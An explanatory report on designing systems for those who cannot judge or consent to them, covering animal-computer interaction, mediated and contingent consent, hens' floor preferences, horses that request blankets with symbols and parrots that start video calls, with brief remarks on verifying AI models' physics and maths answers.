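# Designing systems for users who cannot evaluate or consent to them

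## What design loses when users cannot judge or agree

Designers of computer systems usually learn whether a system works well by asking its users, and they can test unfinished versions on users who agree to take part. But some systems act on someone who cannot judge the system, cannot agree to its use, or both. Examples include a touchscreen for a dog, a pain monitor for a newborn baby, and a care plan for an adult with advanced dementia. An expert who works with an artificial intelligence (AI) model can agree to use it but may be unable to tell whether its answers are right. This report uses *affected party* to mean the animal or person on whom a system acts, whether or not they operate it, because "user" would leave out the newborn, who does not operate the monitor.

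### What the design loop takes from users

The usual method is user-centred design, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides into four activities in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard it confirmed in 2025. Designers study who will use the system and in what setting, specify what those people need from it, build a design or rough prototype to meet those needs, and have users evaluate it. They then revise the design and repeat the process because, according to ISO, many needs emerge only once users have a possible solution in front of them.

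Gould, Boies and colleagues (1987) described one such loop in unusual detail in *The 1984 Olympic Message System*. They built a voice-mail service for the roughly 10,000 athletes and officials at the Los Angeles Olympics. Before writing any code, they showed people printed scripts of how a call would go, and they dropped several functions because of the comments. They revised the English user guide over 200 times. When test participants got stuck, the team asked them what they wished they knew and used the answers to write the help messages.

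By April 1984, the Olympic Message System's designers thought its interface was excellent. They then installed it at a pre-Olympic event with competitors from 65 countries and, within five days, had listed 57 problems. Some European callers mistook the Olympic country code for an international dialling prefix. The delegations from Oman, Colombia, Pakistan, Japan and Korea could not use the system at all. Every earlier test of the sign-on sequence had used English speakers, who turned out to be poorly representative of other users.

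The design loop needs users to show whether the design works for them, either by saying so or by visibly struggling with it, and it needs their permission to test it on them. Permission was easy to get in 1984, when Gould and colleagues recruited people for some tests by offering free coffee and doughnuts. Users' freedom to refuse also makes their judgment more informative. Forty percent of the Olympians used the message system at least once, which counts in its favour because they could have ignored it.

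### Judging and agreeing can fail separately

A woman with dementia may be able to tell a nurse exactly where it hurts, yet be unable to validly consent to an operation because she cannot weigh its consequences. Someone else then has to decide whether to permit the operation, but her judgment of her own pain is still as good as anyone's.

The expert with the AI model is in the opposite position. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. The best agent got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of under $3 per problem. A physicist who gives the same agent a new problem doesn't have the known answers that the testers used to grade it.

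Experts are not always right when they disagree with an AI model. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a re-grading of physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a hard benchmark written by experts. The original grading had rejected the model's answers to 98 of these questions. The re-graders traced 86 of those rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

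Mathematicians have a partial remedy in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. For those, a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. For the rest, somebody has to read the argument, and OpenAI withdrew three papers within days.

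Being unable to judge a system and being unable to agree to it need different remedies. A guardian's consent would not help the physicist, who can already consent. A better way of checking answers would not settle whether a hospital may operate on the woman with dementia. Newborns need both remedies. Animals probably do too, though less completely, because they can show much of what they want and can sometimes walk away.

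### Animals as stakeholders

Animals used machines long before anyone tried to design for them in this way. Rats and pigeons pressed levers in behavioural experiments from the 1930s, and dairy farms began installing milking robots in the early 1990s. In 2011 Clara Mancini, a computing researcher at the Open University in Britain, called for a discipline to study such cases. Her manifesto, *Animal-Computer Interaction (ACI)*, proposed a user-centred approach to technology for animals, with humans and other species alike as "legitimate stakeholders" in every phase of development. ACI is now the research field that designs and studies technology with and for animals. Its projects, according to *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), include sound systems that enrich the lives of zoo elephants and vibrating devices that let handlers signal to detection dogs in distracting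 places.

The choice of the word "stakeholder" mattered because ISO defines a user as a person, which excludes animals. It defines a stakeholder as an individual or organisation with "a right, share, claim or interest" in a system, and a cow readily fits that definition.

Mancini also had a practical argument. The full text of the manifesto, reprinted in Mancini's *Animal-Computer Interaction* (2016), cites seals whose behaviour and welfare changed markedly when researchers fitted them with tags and transmitters, which put at risk the data the researchers wanted. Mancini's *Animal-Computer Interaction* (2012), a conference paper, pointed out that only some of the designer's usual tools presume a user who reasons and talks. Gould's team learned a great deal from watching callers fail, and a designer can watch a dog fail in much the same way. The designer loses the tools that depend on an answer,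 such as asking a stuck participant what they wish they knew.

### Two substitutes for informed consent

The manifesto was less clear about permission. It required researchers to let animals withdraw at any time, and also to obtain "informed consent" for them from whoever is legally responsible. The second demand stretches the term. Mancini and Nannoni (2022), in *Relevance, Impartiality, Welfare and Consent*, take the elements of informed consent from medical ethics: nobody coerces the decision, and the person making it is competent, has adequate information, and understands the immediate and long-term implications. An owner who signs a form may meet all of these conditions, but is agreeing on behalf of the animal that will wear the collar.

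In later work Mancini split the idea in two, and Mancini and Nannoni hold that researchers should always obtain both halves.

Mediated consent is permission that people give on an animal's behalf. They must understand the wider implications of the research, have legal authority, know both the species and the individual animal well, and have an interest in putting its welfare first. These requirements can be split among several parties, such as an owner, a welfare expert and an ethics board, as long as all are met. A *spokesperson* is any person or body that decides or reports on behalf of the affected party.

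Contingent consent is the animal's own choice, from moment to moment, to engage or withdraw. It counts only under three conditions. The animal must be able to explore the surroundings and equipment before and during the procedure. It must have a choice among ways of engaging, such as different controls or rewards. And it must be able to leave, which in practice means having escape routes or a comfortable place to rest. The argument for asking the animal as well as its spokespersons is that no mediator can know what a particular animal wants in a particular room. An animal may find the space frightening for reasons its owner never notices.

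Mancini and Nannoni give the example of Zena, a dog who tested door-opening and light-switching controls meant for assistance dogs. She trained in a familiar place on four days over two weeks, in sessions of at most five minutes, with bedding, water and toys within reach. The researchers ended a session when she walked away, panted lightly, looked elsewhere or sniffed the ground. Because she worked for treats, her participation might not show consent. However, the treats were in addition to her normal diet, so she lost only a snack by walking away. Her willingness would have been much weaker evidence of consent if the researchers had kept her hungry beforehand.

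Britain's Medical Research Council already advises researchers to watch for signs of objection from adults who cannot consent. Such an objection is usually called *dissent*, and agreement from someone who cannot give informed consent is called *assent*.

An animal's responses and its spokespersons' decisions each have to make up for what the other lacks. An animal can respond to a cramped box or a loud noise, but it cannot refuse a harm it cannot sense, such as liver damage that a drug causes a month later. Spokespersons can foresee that damage, but they have interests of their own. Mancini and Nannoni note that vets put as much weight on preventing harm as on the owner's right to choose, and that some animals may be safer outside the consent process altogether.

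### Four principles and the 3Rs

The established ethics of animal research does not take an animal's refusal into account. It rests on the "3Rs", which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959: replacement (use alternatives to animals where possible), reduction (use as few animals as possible) and refinement (make them suffer as little as possible). A European Union directive of 2010 made the 3Rs a firm legal requirement. Mancini and Nannoni credit the 3Rs with real gains for animals, but object that they assume animals cannot consent and allow harm to them when the expected benefit to society is large enough. A protocol that satisfies all three can go ahead even if the animal refuses to take part.

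Mancini and Nannoni put four principles beside the 3Rs, together with a five-point scoring template for applying them.

Relevance means that researchers should involve an animal only in work that benefits that animal or at least matters to it. This is partly a matter of fairness, since the 3Rs allow one party to bear the burdens while another gets the benefits. It also makes for better design. Testing on mice would be a bad way to develop a touchscreen for macaques, much as testing on English speakers was a bad way to develop a sign-on sequence for users worldwide. The principle of replacement therefore applies only in part, because swapping one species for another, even a less sentient one, solves nothing unless the new animals have a stake in the result.

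Impartiality means protecting all participants because they take part, whatever their species, whereas European law protects cats and dogs more than similarly complex animals. Reduction also fits design awkwardly, because it treats animals as interchangeable sample members, while a designer wants to know how individual dogs differ.

The welfare principle puts the interests of the individual animal before those of science and society. Mancini and Nannoni take their definition of welfare from the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who says an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Refinement is the closest of the 3Rs to this principle, but it allows suffering that cannot be reduced without spoiling the data. None of the 3Rs corresponds to the consent principle, in either its mediated or its contingent form.

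The principles are easy to apply in extreme cases. One study that Mancini and Nannoni score badly on every principle dosed nine mice with commercial pesticides through a stomach tube, and the mice on the highest doses died within hours. A harder case is a study of a health monitor for cows, in which 12 animals wore a halter with a pressure sensor across the nose for 14 days. Nothing suggests that a cow could refuse the halter, but Mancini and Nannoni find that the direct benefit to the cows may offset this. Their judgement is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that researchers always obtain both kinds of consent. If a large enough benefit can make up for an animal's inability to refuse, contingent consent is only one consideration among several, and the person who weighs them is again acting as the animal's spokesperson.

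### Evidence about an experience nobody can report

Besides permission, designers need users' judgment of the design. When users cannot put that judgment into words, designers rely on proxy measures, which are observable things that stand in for the experience or quality that matters. These measures come from five main sources, each with a typical error.

- Choice. In a preference test, an experimenter offers two or more options and records which one the animal takes or stays with. The error is to assume that the animal picks what it likes best. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys chose between two icons with the same overall rate of reward but different risks. The icon they passed over shrank and eventually disappeared. Every so often the monkeys chose the icon they liked less, simply to keep it on the screen.
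- Effort. Choices only rank the options. To find out how much an animal values one of them, experimenters make it work for access, an approach that *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* applies to mice. The error is to mistake a passing state for a lasting value. A hungry mouse will work harder for food than a full one, and *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* warns that past experience and current motivation both shift what animals choose.
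- Behaviour. Observers look for facial expressions, repetitive movements, aggression or withdrawal. Here the error lies in the reading, since a human decides what the movement means and may see a human feeling in it.
- Physiology. Stress hormones in the blood are among the most traditional indicators, as *Preference and Motivation Tests for Body Tactile Stimulation in Fish* notes. They also respond to the laboratory. Mancini and Nannoni point out that rough handling and poor housing can alter an animal's hormones, so a researcher who catches an animal to take blood may end up measuring the catching.
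- Spokespersons' reports. An owner, parent or nurse often knows the affected party better than any instrument does. The error is to hear the spokesperson's interest as the affected party's. Farmers, for example, long agreed to veterinary treatment mainly to preserve the value of the animal.

Designers may be tempted to claim too much even from a clean result. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* cautions that a preference for something does not prove that the animal suffers without it, or that the thing is good for the animal's health. Because the five errors mostly have different causes, agreement between two sources should be more convincing than repeated measurements from one source.

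### Four questions for every case

The signal that designers take from the affected party may be a hen's choice of floor, a baby's grimace or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ratings that people give to an AI model's answers. For some systems, designers take no signal from that party.

When people cannot evaluate or consent to a system that affects them, it matters who speaks for them and what that representative stands to gain. How the representative can decide also depends on the affected person's history. A relative can try to decide as an adult with dementia would once have decided, which lawyers call substituted judgement, but this is impossible for a newborn, who has no past views to draw on.

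A good test of the signal can show that it is wrong. One example is a blind test, in which the helper or judge lacks information that could let them supply the answer themselves. Gould's team trusted their signal until they tried the system on people from 65 countries.

One test of a design is whether the affected party can refuse it and what happens to them if they do. In robotic milking, the cow walks up to the machine by herself, and Mancini describes the milking as voluntary. But Mancini also notes in the manifesto that farmers have culled cows that did not engage with the robots. After such a cull, every cow left in the herd uses the machine, so a visitor would see only willing cows.

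## Hens choosing a floor and horses asking for a blanket

Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964), a book about intensive farming, provoked such outrage in Britain that the government appointed a committee under Professor Rogers Brambell to investigate. The committee's 1965 report strongly criticised battery cages, the small wire cages used for laying hens. It listed natural behaviours that the cages prevent, such as scratching and dustbathing, and judged fine wire mesh unsuitable for hens' feet. Ian Duncan, who later surveyed 40 years of research on cages, notes that the committee had little hard evidence for its conclusions.

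In a 1973 experiment, B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between different types of battery-cage floor. The hens' choices did not match the Brambell committee's judgement about mesh. The committee had meant to speak for the hens, but its members could only guess how a floor feels to a bird's foot.

The committee's list of frustrated behaviours is open to a similar doubt. Marian Dawkins, the biologist whose definition of welfare Mancini and Nannoni adopted, points out in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* (2023) that being chased and caught by a predator is natural too, so the fact that a behaviour is natural doesn't show that a hen is worse off without it. She wants evidence that the behaviour matters to the animal itself.

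### What a hen will give up

In an early experiment, reported in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) gave hens access to both a battery cage and a larger indoor pen with wood shavings on the floor, and they showed no preference. Dawkins suggested that the two may not have seemed different enough to them. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze with one drink at each end, they went to both sides equally often and rarely drank anything. An even split can therefore mean either that an animal is indifferent or that the test doesn't reveal its preference.

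When Dawkins offered an outdoor run in place of the pen, the hens clearly preferred it to the cage. Dawkins then tested how much such things mattered to the hens by making them choose between two things they liked. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred larger cages to smaller ones and grass floors to wire, but chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reported that hens would enter cages in which they could hardly turn around if the floor had litter (loose material they could scratch in).

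### Making animals pay in effort

Those hens paid for a better floor with space. Experimenters can vary the price more finely by charging in effort, such as pecks at a key, and then borrow a measure from economics. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount taken divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose a hen pecks a key to earn food and time on litter, and an experimenter raises the price of each from 10 pecks to 11, which is a rise of 10%. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

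| What the hen works for | Taken at 10 pecks each | Taken at 11 pecks each | Elasticity | Total pecks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portions of food | 100 | 98 | −2% ÷ 10% = −0.2 | 1,000, then 1,078 |
| Minutes on litter | 100 | 80 | −20% ÷ 10% = −2 | 1,000, then 880 |

The hen's demand for food is inelastic (between 0 and −1), so she works harder in total to keep nearly the same amount. Her demand for litter is elastic (beyond −1), so she gives up a fifth of it and ends up pecking less. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argues that an animal is very likely to suffer when deprived of something for which its demand is inelastic. Designers of farms, zoos and laboratories should therefore provide those things first.

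Results from real hens are less clear-cut than the example. In early experiments of this kind, hens did not treat litter as a necessity, though the results were preliminary. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes a Dawkins experiment in which hens normally chose a cage with litter and no food over a wire-floored cage with food, but chose the cage with food if they had gone without food beforehand.

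Elasticity also leaves out how much work the animal has to do before the requirement rises, an objection that Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) raise in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*. Suppose one hen will give at most 50 pecks for her first minute on litter, 30 for the second and 10 for the third, while another will give at most 5, 3 and 1. If the pecks required per minute rise by the same percentage from matching points, such as 10 for the first hen and 1 for the second, both hens reduce their time on litter by the same proportion. Their elasticities are therefore equal, even though the first hen will work ten times as hard for each minute.

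Consumer surplus, the alternative that Kirkden and colleagues examine, does differ between the two hens. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, in *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, define it as the area under the demand curve, which is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90 pecks for the first hen and 9 for the second. They ran their tests over four years on mink housed in a "closed economy", where an animal gets a resource only by working for it. If the mink could also get the resource free at other times, they would have less reason to work for it, and the experimenter would underestimate its value to them.

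*Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses* used measures other than choice to test whether hens were better off in the housing they preferred. Some hens lived in 9-square-metre pens with perches, platforms and dustbathing material, each attached to a copy of the plain 1.5-square-metre pens in which other hens lived. A camera recorded where the hens were for 60 days, and the study corrected for the difference in size, since a hen wandering at random would spend six times as long in the larger pen. The hens preferred the enriched housing, and those living in it startled much less, which supported the preference as a sign of better welfare. Their judgement bias, a measure of how optimistically an animal treats an ambiguous cue, changed little and so gave little support.

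### Teaching horses to ask

A hen in a choice test walks into the cage it wants. In Norway, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues taught horses to ask a person for what they wanted by touching a board (*Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, 2016). A horizontal bar meant "put a blanket on", a vertical bar meant "take the blanket off" and a plain white board meant "no change". Karina Bech Gleerup, a Danish researcher outside the team, said in Science Norway's *Horses can communicate through symbols* that scientists had doubted whether horses could use two-dimensional symbols to communicate.

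Training took 10 to 15 minutes a day and had ten steps, most of which Nadeau (2022) describes in *Equine Management*:

- Steps 1 to 4: the horse learned to walk up to a board and touch it with its muzzle. The trainer marked each correct touch with a sharp "Ya!", because a clicker was too hard to work in winter gloves, and gave a thin slice of carrot. The horse moved on after eight firm touches in a row.
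- Step 5: the trainer showed one bar at a time and carried out its meaning at once. A blanketed horse that touched the vertical bar got a carrot and lost its blanket.
- Step 6: both bars appeared together, and only the one that could change the horse's present state earned a carrot.
- Step 7: the trainers put a thick blanket on the horse until it was hot, and checked that it touched "blanket off". On another day they kept it outside in rain or chilly weather without a blanket until it tensed its body or tucked in its tail, and checked for "blanket on".
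- Step 8: the horse had to choose correctly 12 times in a row.
- Step 9: the trainers introduced the white board. Touching it earned a carrot and changed nothing.
- Step 10: the horse chose freely between "no change" and whichever change was possible, and went through more heat and cold sessions so that it felt the consequences of its choice.

The horses reached the free choice on day 11 on average, and all 23 succeeded within the 14-day limit. In later tests, each horse spent two hours outdoors in the day's weather, then chose between two boards and received a treat whichever it touched. If it chose "no change", the handlers performed a sham blanketing before taking the horse back.

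The method nearly failed with a young horse named Blue, who always touched the symbol for a change. The researchers wrote, as quoted in Valley News, that he "seemed to enjoy the event of blankets taken on and off". He had learned what the boards did and was using them to get something he apparently liked, so his choices didn't show whether he was warm enough. The trainers gave him extra heat and cold sessions until his choices followed his comfort. That was reasonable in a study of blankets, but it also trained him out of a preference of his own. Without the temperature changes as a check, his handlers could have concluded that he had strong preferences about when to wear a blanket.

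### Weather as an outside check

On sunny days at about 22°C, all ten horses wearing blankets asked to have them removed, and the twelve bare horses asked for no change. At about 7°C in continuous rain, the ten blanketed horses chose to stay covered, and ten of the twelve bare horses asked for a blanket. The other two asked for no change, but MRCVSonline's *Horses 'can communicate their preferences with humans'* reports that they requested blankets on later days, one at −12°C and the other at 1°C with sleet.

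Accounts of the experiment differ on whether it involved 23 horses or 22. According to Horse Illustrated's *Horses Learn to Communicate Blanket Preferences with Symbols*, 23 completed the training, but one, Katug, died shortly afterwards. He evidently lived long enough for some cold-weather tests, because the team's later paper lists him among the horses who always kept their blankets on and adds that he was never tested above 5°C. The comparison between warm and cold days therefore includes only 22 horses.

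The other disagreement is over how many symbols the horses could choose from. EarthSky's *How to ask a horse what it wants* describes a choice of three. The horses had learned three symbols, but Mejdell and colleagues offered them two boards in each test.

A horse that touches one of two boards at random ends up without a blanket half the time. The probability that all 22 horses would end up without one on the warm days by chance is (1/2)²², or about 1 in 4.2 million. The probability that at least 20 of the 22 would end up wearing one in the rain by chance is 254/2²², or about 1 in 16,500. If the tests were independent, the probability of both results would be about 1 in 69 billion.

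That figure slightly overstates the evidence because it treats each horse's two answers as unrelated. A more careful calculation uses only the horses that gave different answers on the two occasions. All 20 of them wanted to be bare in the warmth and covered in the rain. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

Besides luck, unintentional cues from the handlers could explain the horses' choices. The handlers could feel the weather themselves, and if they also knew what each board meant, they might have nudged the horses toward one. According to Horse Illustrated, the researchers argued that giving a treat for either choice removed this bias. That keeps the carrot from acting as a hint, but a handler's glance or posture still could. The evidence would be stronger if the handler did not know the symbols, as in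 the blind tests that investigators have used on people's helpers.

Some horses gave better evidence by asking before their turn. Once they understood that the boards worked, they called to the trainers and ran towards them, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Boing Boing (2016). When trainers let several of these horses choose early, the horses asked for their blankets to come off, and they were sweaty underneath. The horses had started these exchanges, and trainers could confirm the sweat without interpreting the boards, though on a warm day a trainer might have guessed that a horse was too hot.

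A follow-up with many more tests makes unintended cues an even less likely explanation. Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses*, tested the trained horses 355 times between −16°C and 23°C. The horses' choices followed details of the weather that the training had not singled out. On a still, cloudy day at −1°C, all four horses tested kept their blankets on. On a still, sunny day at −5°C, four out of six asked to have them off. Horses in blankets always kept them on in rain but did so in only 59% of tests in snow or sleet. The researchers suggest that snow does not melt easily on a thick coat, so the skin stays dry. A handler's cues could have produced these choices only if they had varied with the way sun, rain and snow affect heat loss.

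The horses' choices also showed that owners, who had consented to the study and decided each horse's normal routine, sometimes misjudged what their horses wanted. Knut Bøe, one of the researchers, told EQUUS, in *Training horses to choose their own blankets*, that horses generally wanted to go without a blanket more often than their owners would have wished. But owners also made the opposite mistake. A horse called Alto, whose owner normally turned him out without a blanket, asked for one in 87.5% of his tests, while another horse, Maibrun, asked in only 22.2%. A rule to use fewer blankets would have suited Maibrun but denied Alto the blanket he usually asked for.

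### Familiarity, missing options and later health

Animals may choose what they are used to. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, prior experience strongly influenced the hens' choice between cage and run, and battery-kept hens came to prefer the run only after it had become familiar. A single test on the first day could have led Dawkins to conclude that hens like cages.

The horses showed a similar pattern. In calm, dry, cloudy weather, bare horses were evenly split between the two boards at −2°C, and blanketed horses at 6°C. Between those temperatures, both groups tended to stay as they were. The 2019 study's fitted equations imply that, at 2°C, a typical blanketed horse would keep its blanket about two times in three and a typical bare horse would stay bare about seven times in ten. Testing only one group would give the wrong idea of what horses in general want at that temperature.

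Mejdell and colleagues suggest that horses without blankets get used to the cold, and that horses ask for a change only when they are uncomfortably hot or cold. Both are plausible, and a blanketed horse is also physically warmer when it chooses. The study cannot separate these effects from a preference for the familiar, because owners' routines determined whether each horse started with a blanket. Assigning blankets at random for some weeks before the tests would help separate them. For now, the horses' choices at the boards are most trustworthy where both groups agree, which they do in hard frost and above 20°C.

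An animal also cannot choose an option it isn't offered. The choices of Hughes and Black's hens support fine mesh over other battery-cage floors, but they are a weak argument for wire, because Dawkins's hens would squeeze into a tiny cage to stand on litter. The horses chose between a blanket their owner had picked and no blanket, and either way they went back to the paddock for at least an hour. Horses are known to use shelters more in wind and rain, so some that asked for a blanket might have preferred a roof, which they could not ask for with the boards.

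The objection about health is harder to answer with a better experiment. Even a well-fitting blanket can make the skin sore, and a horse that chooses warmth today isn't considering the risk of a sore next month. Wanting a blanket also doesn't show that the horse needs one. Earlier research estimated that cold-adapted adult horses must spend extra energy to keep warm only below −15°C, their lower critical temperature. Yet in still, cloudy weather at −2°C, horses without blankets asked for one half the time, when most could presumably have coped without it.

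Dawkins's definition of welfare, that an animal is healthy and has what it wants, is a good reply to this because it doesn't rely on preferences alone. A vet can examine the skin under the blanket, and the horse can indicate whether it is comfortable. If the skin is sore but the horse wants the blanket, the owner can often look for another option, such as a blanket that fits better or a shelter. When there isn't one, somebody has to weigh soreness against warmth on the horse's behalf, and the definition doesn't specify how much each should count.

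## Parrots that start their own video calls

The Norwegian horses could usually ask for a blanket only when a handler offered them the boards. In *Birds of a Feather Video-Flock Together*, Kleinberger, Cunha and colleagues (2023) wanted to let pet parrots start the exchange. A parrot rang a bell and touched a photograph of another parrot, and its owner then placed a video call to that parrot's home.

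Most parrot species live in large flocks in the wild, while many pet parrots have little or no company of their own kind. Nearly 40% of cockatoos and African greys damage their own feathers, a habit that researchers link partly to poor psychological well-being. A second parrot doesn't always help, because birds forced together may fight. Meeting other owners' birds is risky too, since about 43% of parrots have avian ganglioneuritis, a fatal wasting disease.

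### A bell, then a photograph

Eighteen parrots began the study, in groups of three or four. During two weeks of training, owners encouraged each bird to touch the bell three times and then a photograph three times, and gave it a treat after each touch. A video call followed, starting with the sound off and the tablet at a distance. The owner turned up the sound and moved the tablet closer once the bird looked comfortable. Each bird met every other member of its group twice. Three birds stayed as far from the tablet as they could, and the researchers released them from the study.

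The other 15 entered an open phase of up to ten weeks, in new groups of two or three. In each of eight three-hour sessions, a bird had its bell within reach and could make up to two calls of at most five minutes each. It no longer got treats. When the bird rang the bell, its owner showed it the photographs and placed a call only if it touched one.

Kleinberger and colleagues required the second touch as corroboration, an extra step to confirm the animal's choice. A parrot may knock a bell by accident or ring it because it likes the noise, but it is much less likely to ring the bell and then touch a photograph without meaning to. The photographs also let a bird choose whom to call. Their order changed between sessions so that a bird that habitually touched the left-hand picture would not appear to have a favourite friend. Six of the 15 birds were in pairs, however, and had only one photograph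 to touch, so they could confirm that they wanted a call but could not choose between partners.

Requiring two steps is better at ruling out accidental requests than at showing why a parrot wants a call. A parrot that has learned that the sequence brings its owner over with a tablet may perform both steps for the owner's company. Two steps also take more effort than one, but the researchers never varied the effort required. Dawkins and others did so with hens. Without that variation, we can't tell how much a bird valued a call.

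Kleinberger and colleagues describe agency in technology use as "consent plus capacity". Consent means that the animal chooses to use the technology without coercion, which is close to Mancini's contingent consent. Capacity means that the animal has a way to express that choice. A parrot can walk away from a call that its owner starts, but without something like the bell it has no clear way to ask for one. The bell doesn't help until the parrot has learned what it does, which is why the training came first.

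The parrot receiving a call had less agency than the one making it. A human answered every call in the open phase, and a bird that didn't want a call could only turn away or leave. Browning and Veit (2025) point out in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction* that designers could easily let birds decide whether to receive a call.

Neither bird could hang up, so owners had to end a call when their bird walked or flew away, fluttered its wings, made sharp cries or faced away from the screen for long. Jennifer Cunha, a parrot behaviourist on the team, checked the recordings and found eight cases in which an owner had missed earlier signs that a bird had had enough. The researchers warn that enthusiastic owners tend to miss such signs, so a parrot's freedom to withdraw depended partly on someone who hoped the call would go well.

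### 147 calls

The 15 parrots made 147 calls, or 63% of the 234 they could have made. The maximum would have been 240, but one group of three missed a session. All 15 birds made at least one call, but the researchers had released three other birds after training.

The birds differed widely in how often they called. One made only three calls in the whole phase, while two made 16, the maximum allowed. On average, birds used both of their calls in 53% of sessions, one call in 21% and none in 25%. Groups also varied widely, with one making 26% of its possible calls and another 94%.

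Birds that received many calls also made many, which the researchers interpret as a sign of shared social motivation within groups. But in a pair, one bird's outgoing calls are the other's incoming calls, so the correlation largely shows that birds in the same group called about equally often. Reciprocity, a shared timetable, or one owner's enthusiasm influencing another owner could explain that, and with only six groups it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

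About 60% of calls lasted the full five minutes. The caller lost interest early in about 22%, and so stayed interested in roughly 78%. (The paper gives 86%, which doesn't match its own breakdown of how calls ended.) The researchers had set the limits because they wanted to spare birds and owners from fatigue, and because nobody knew whether parrots might become too attached to a bird on a screen. Since calls ended at five minutes, it's impossible to tell whether a parrot that stayed to the end was content with that or would have stayed for an hour.

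The most telling observations are of individual birds that had an alternative to calling. One parrotlet usually flew off when a call began and came back only if a certain other bird was on the screen. His owner also reported that he still earned treats for using several other apps but got none for video calls, and that he chose the calls every time they were available. If the report is accurate, he was giving up food for calls. However, the report comes from one owner, and nobody set up the choice as an experiment.

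### Live birds and recordings

A parrot might ring the bell to see any moving picture, or to get the attention that comes with it. During the first study, the team decided against comparing live calls with recordings, partly because a recording might deceive the birds. The team made the comparison in a later six-month study. According to the University of Glasgow's *Polly wants a chatter* (2024), each of nine parrots had six sessions in which the bell led to a live bird and six in which it led to a recording of one. With two calls allowed per session, the birds could make up to 108 calls of each kind in total.

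| | Live bird | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls started, out of 108 | 65 | 40 |
| Sessions in which the bird used both calls | 46% | about 25% |
| Average time engaged | 266 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Owners who thought their bird responded positively | 77% | 70% |

The times are less reliable than the counts. The university reports a total of 561 minutes of live calls, but 65 calls averaging 266 seconds come to only 288 minutes.

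The birds' behaviour differed between the two conditions far more than their owners' opinions did. Birds started 38% fewer calls when the bell led to a recording, while the share of owners who saw a positive response fell by only seven percentage points. Owners probably knew which sessions were live, which should have widened the gap in their ratings if they expected live calls to be better. The owners may still have been right, since a parrot can enjoy both kinds of call and prefer one. But a designer with only the owners' ratings would have had little reason to prefer live calls, which take far more work to arrange.

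The comparison also weakens the idea that the parrots rang only for their owners' attention, because the owner brought the tablet in both conditions. It can't rule out that the birds were drawn to the person at the other end of the call. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Taught Pet Parrots to Video Call Each Other* mentions reports from the first study that some birds grew attached to the people who looked after their virtual friends. In the training phase of that study, nine of the 18 birds reacted when the person at the other end spoke their name. A recording can include a person's voice, but the person can't respond to the bird. Live calls in which the people stay silent and out of view could help separate the birds' interest in each other from their interest in the people.

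Fading novelty could also have produced this gap if the live sessions came first. Ilyena Hirskyj-Douglas, who led the study, called it small and said it did not settle whether parrots know that a bird on the screen is live.

### Whether the calls did the parrots good

A parrot that keeps ringing evidently wants something, but getting it may not make the parrot better off. The 2023 study's evidence on this comes almost entirely from owners. All of them described their bird's experience as positive, and all but one thought the benefits went beyond immediate enjoyment. One said their parrot had learned to forage from the calls after a year of failed lessons at home. Another parrot began to fly more after watching its partner.

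The calls may have caused these changes, but the study had no comparison group of parrots without calls. During those three months the birds also received training, a new object to play with and hours of their owners' attention, any of which might have made them calmer or bolder.

The owners were also unusually keen. MIT Media Lab's *Parrot Communication Study*, the consent form for the research, told them they had been selected because they were interested in the field and had a parrot "who could benefit" from talking to others remotely. The researchers found them through social media and Parrot Kindergarten, an online coaching programme that Cunha leads, and accepted only people with some experience of training animals. Such owners may be better than most at noticing when a parrot is uneasy, but they are also likely to hope that the calls will work. They agreed to the study as the parrots'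 spokespersons and were also the main witnesses to its benefits.

The evidence is also limited because only parrots with no known behavioural problems could take part. That was a sensible precaution in a first study, but it excluded the feather-pluckers whose distress was a large part of the case for video calls. A stronger test would recruit such birds and randomly assign some to calls and others to the same amount of time with their owner and a tablet, but no other parrot. Someone who didn't know which birds had made calls could then count plucking and pacing in recordings of all the birds.

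### Control as part of welfare

Arguably, ringing the bell is good for a parrot whatever happens next. Browning and Veit define welfare as the balance of an animal's pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and hold that choice and control can improve it indirectly by letting the animal get what it likes, including things its keepers would never have guessed. When researchers let saki monkeys in a zoo choose among sounds, for example, the monkeys often chose traffic noise. Choice and control can also improve welfare directly, because making something happen may be pleasant in itself.

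As evidence of the direct effect, Browning and Veit cite zoo animals that show fewer signs of stress when they can move between indoors and outdoors, even if they stay in one place. Monkeys and rodents with a light switch will press it whether the light is on or off. Maned wolves spend a lot of time searching for scattered food even when the same food is on a tray. Browning and Veit concede that instinct or boredom could explain some of this. Blue, the horse that kept asking for his blanket to go on and off, may have enjoyed the same kind of control.

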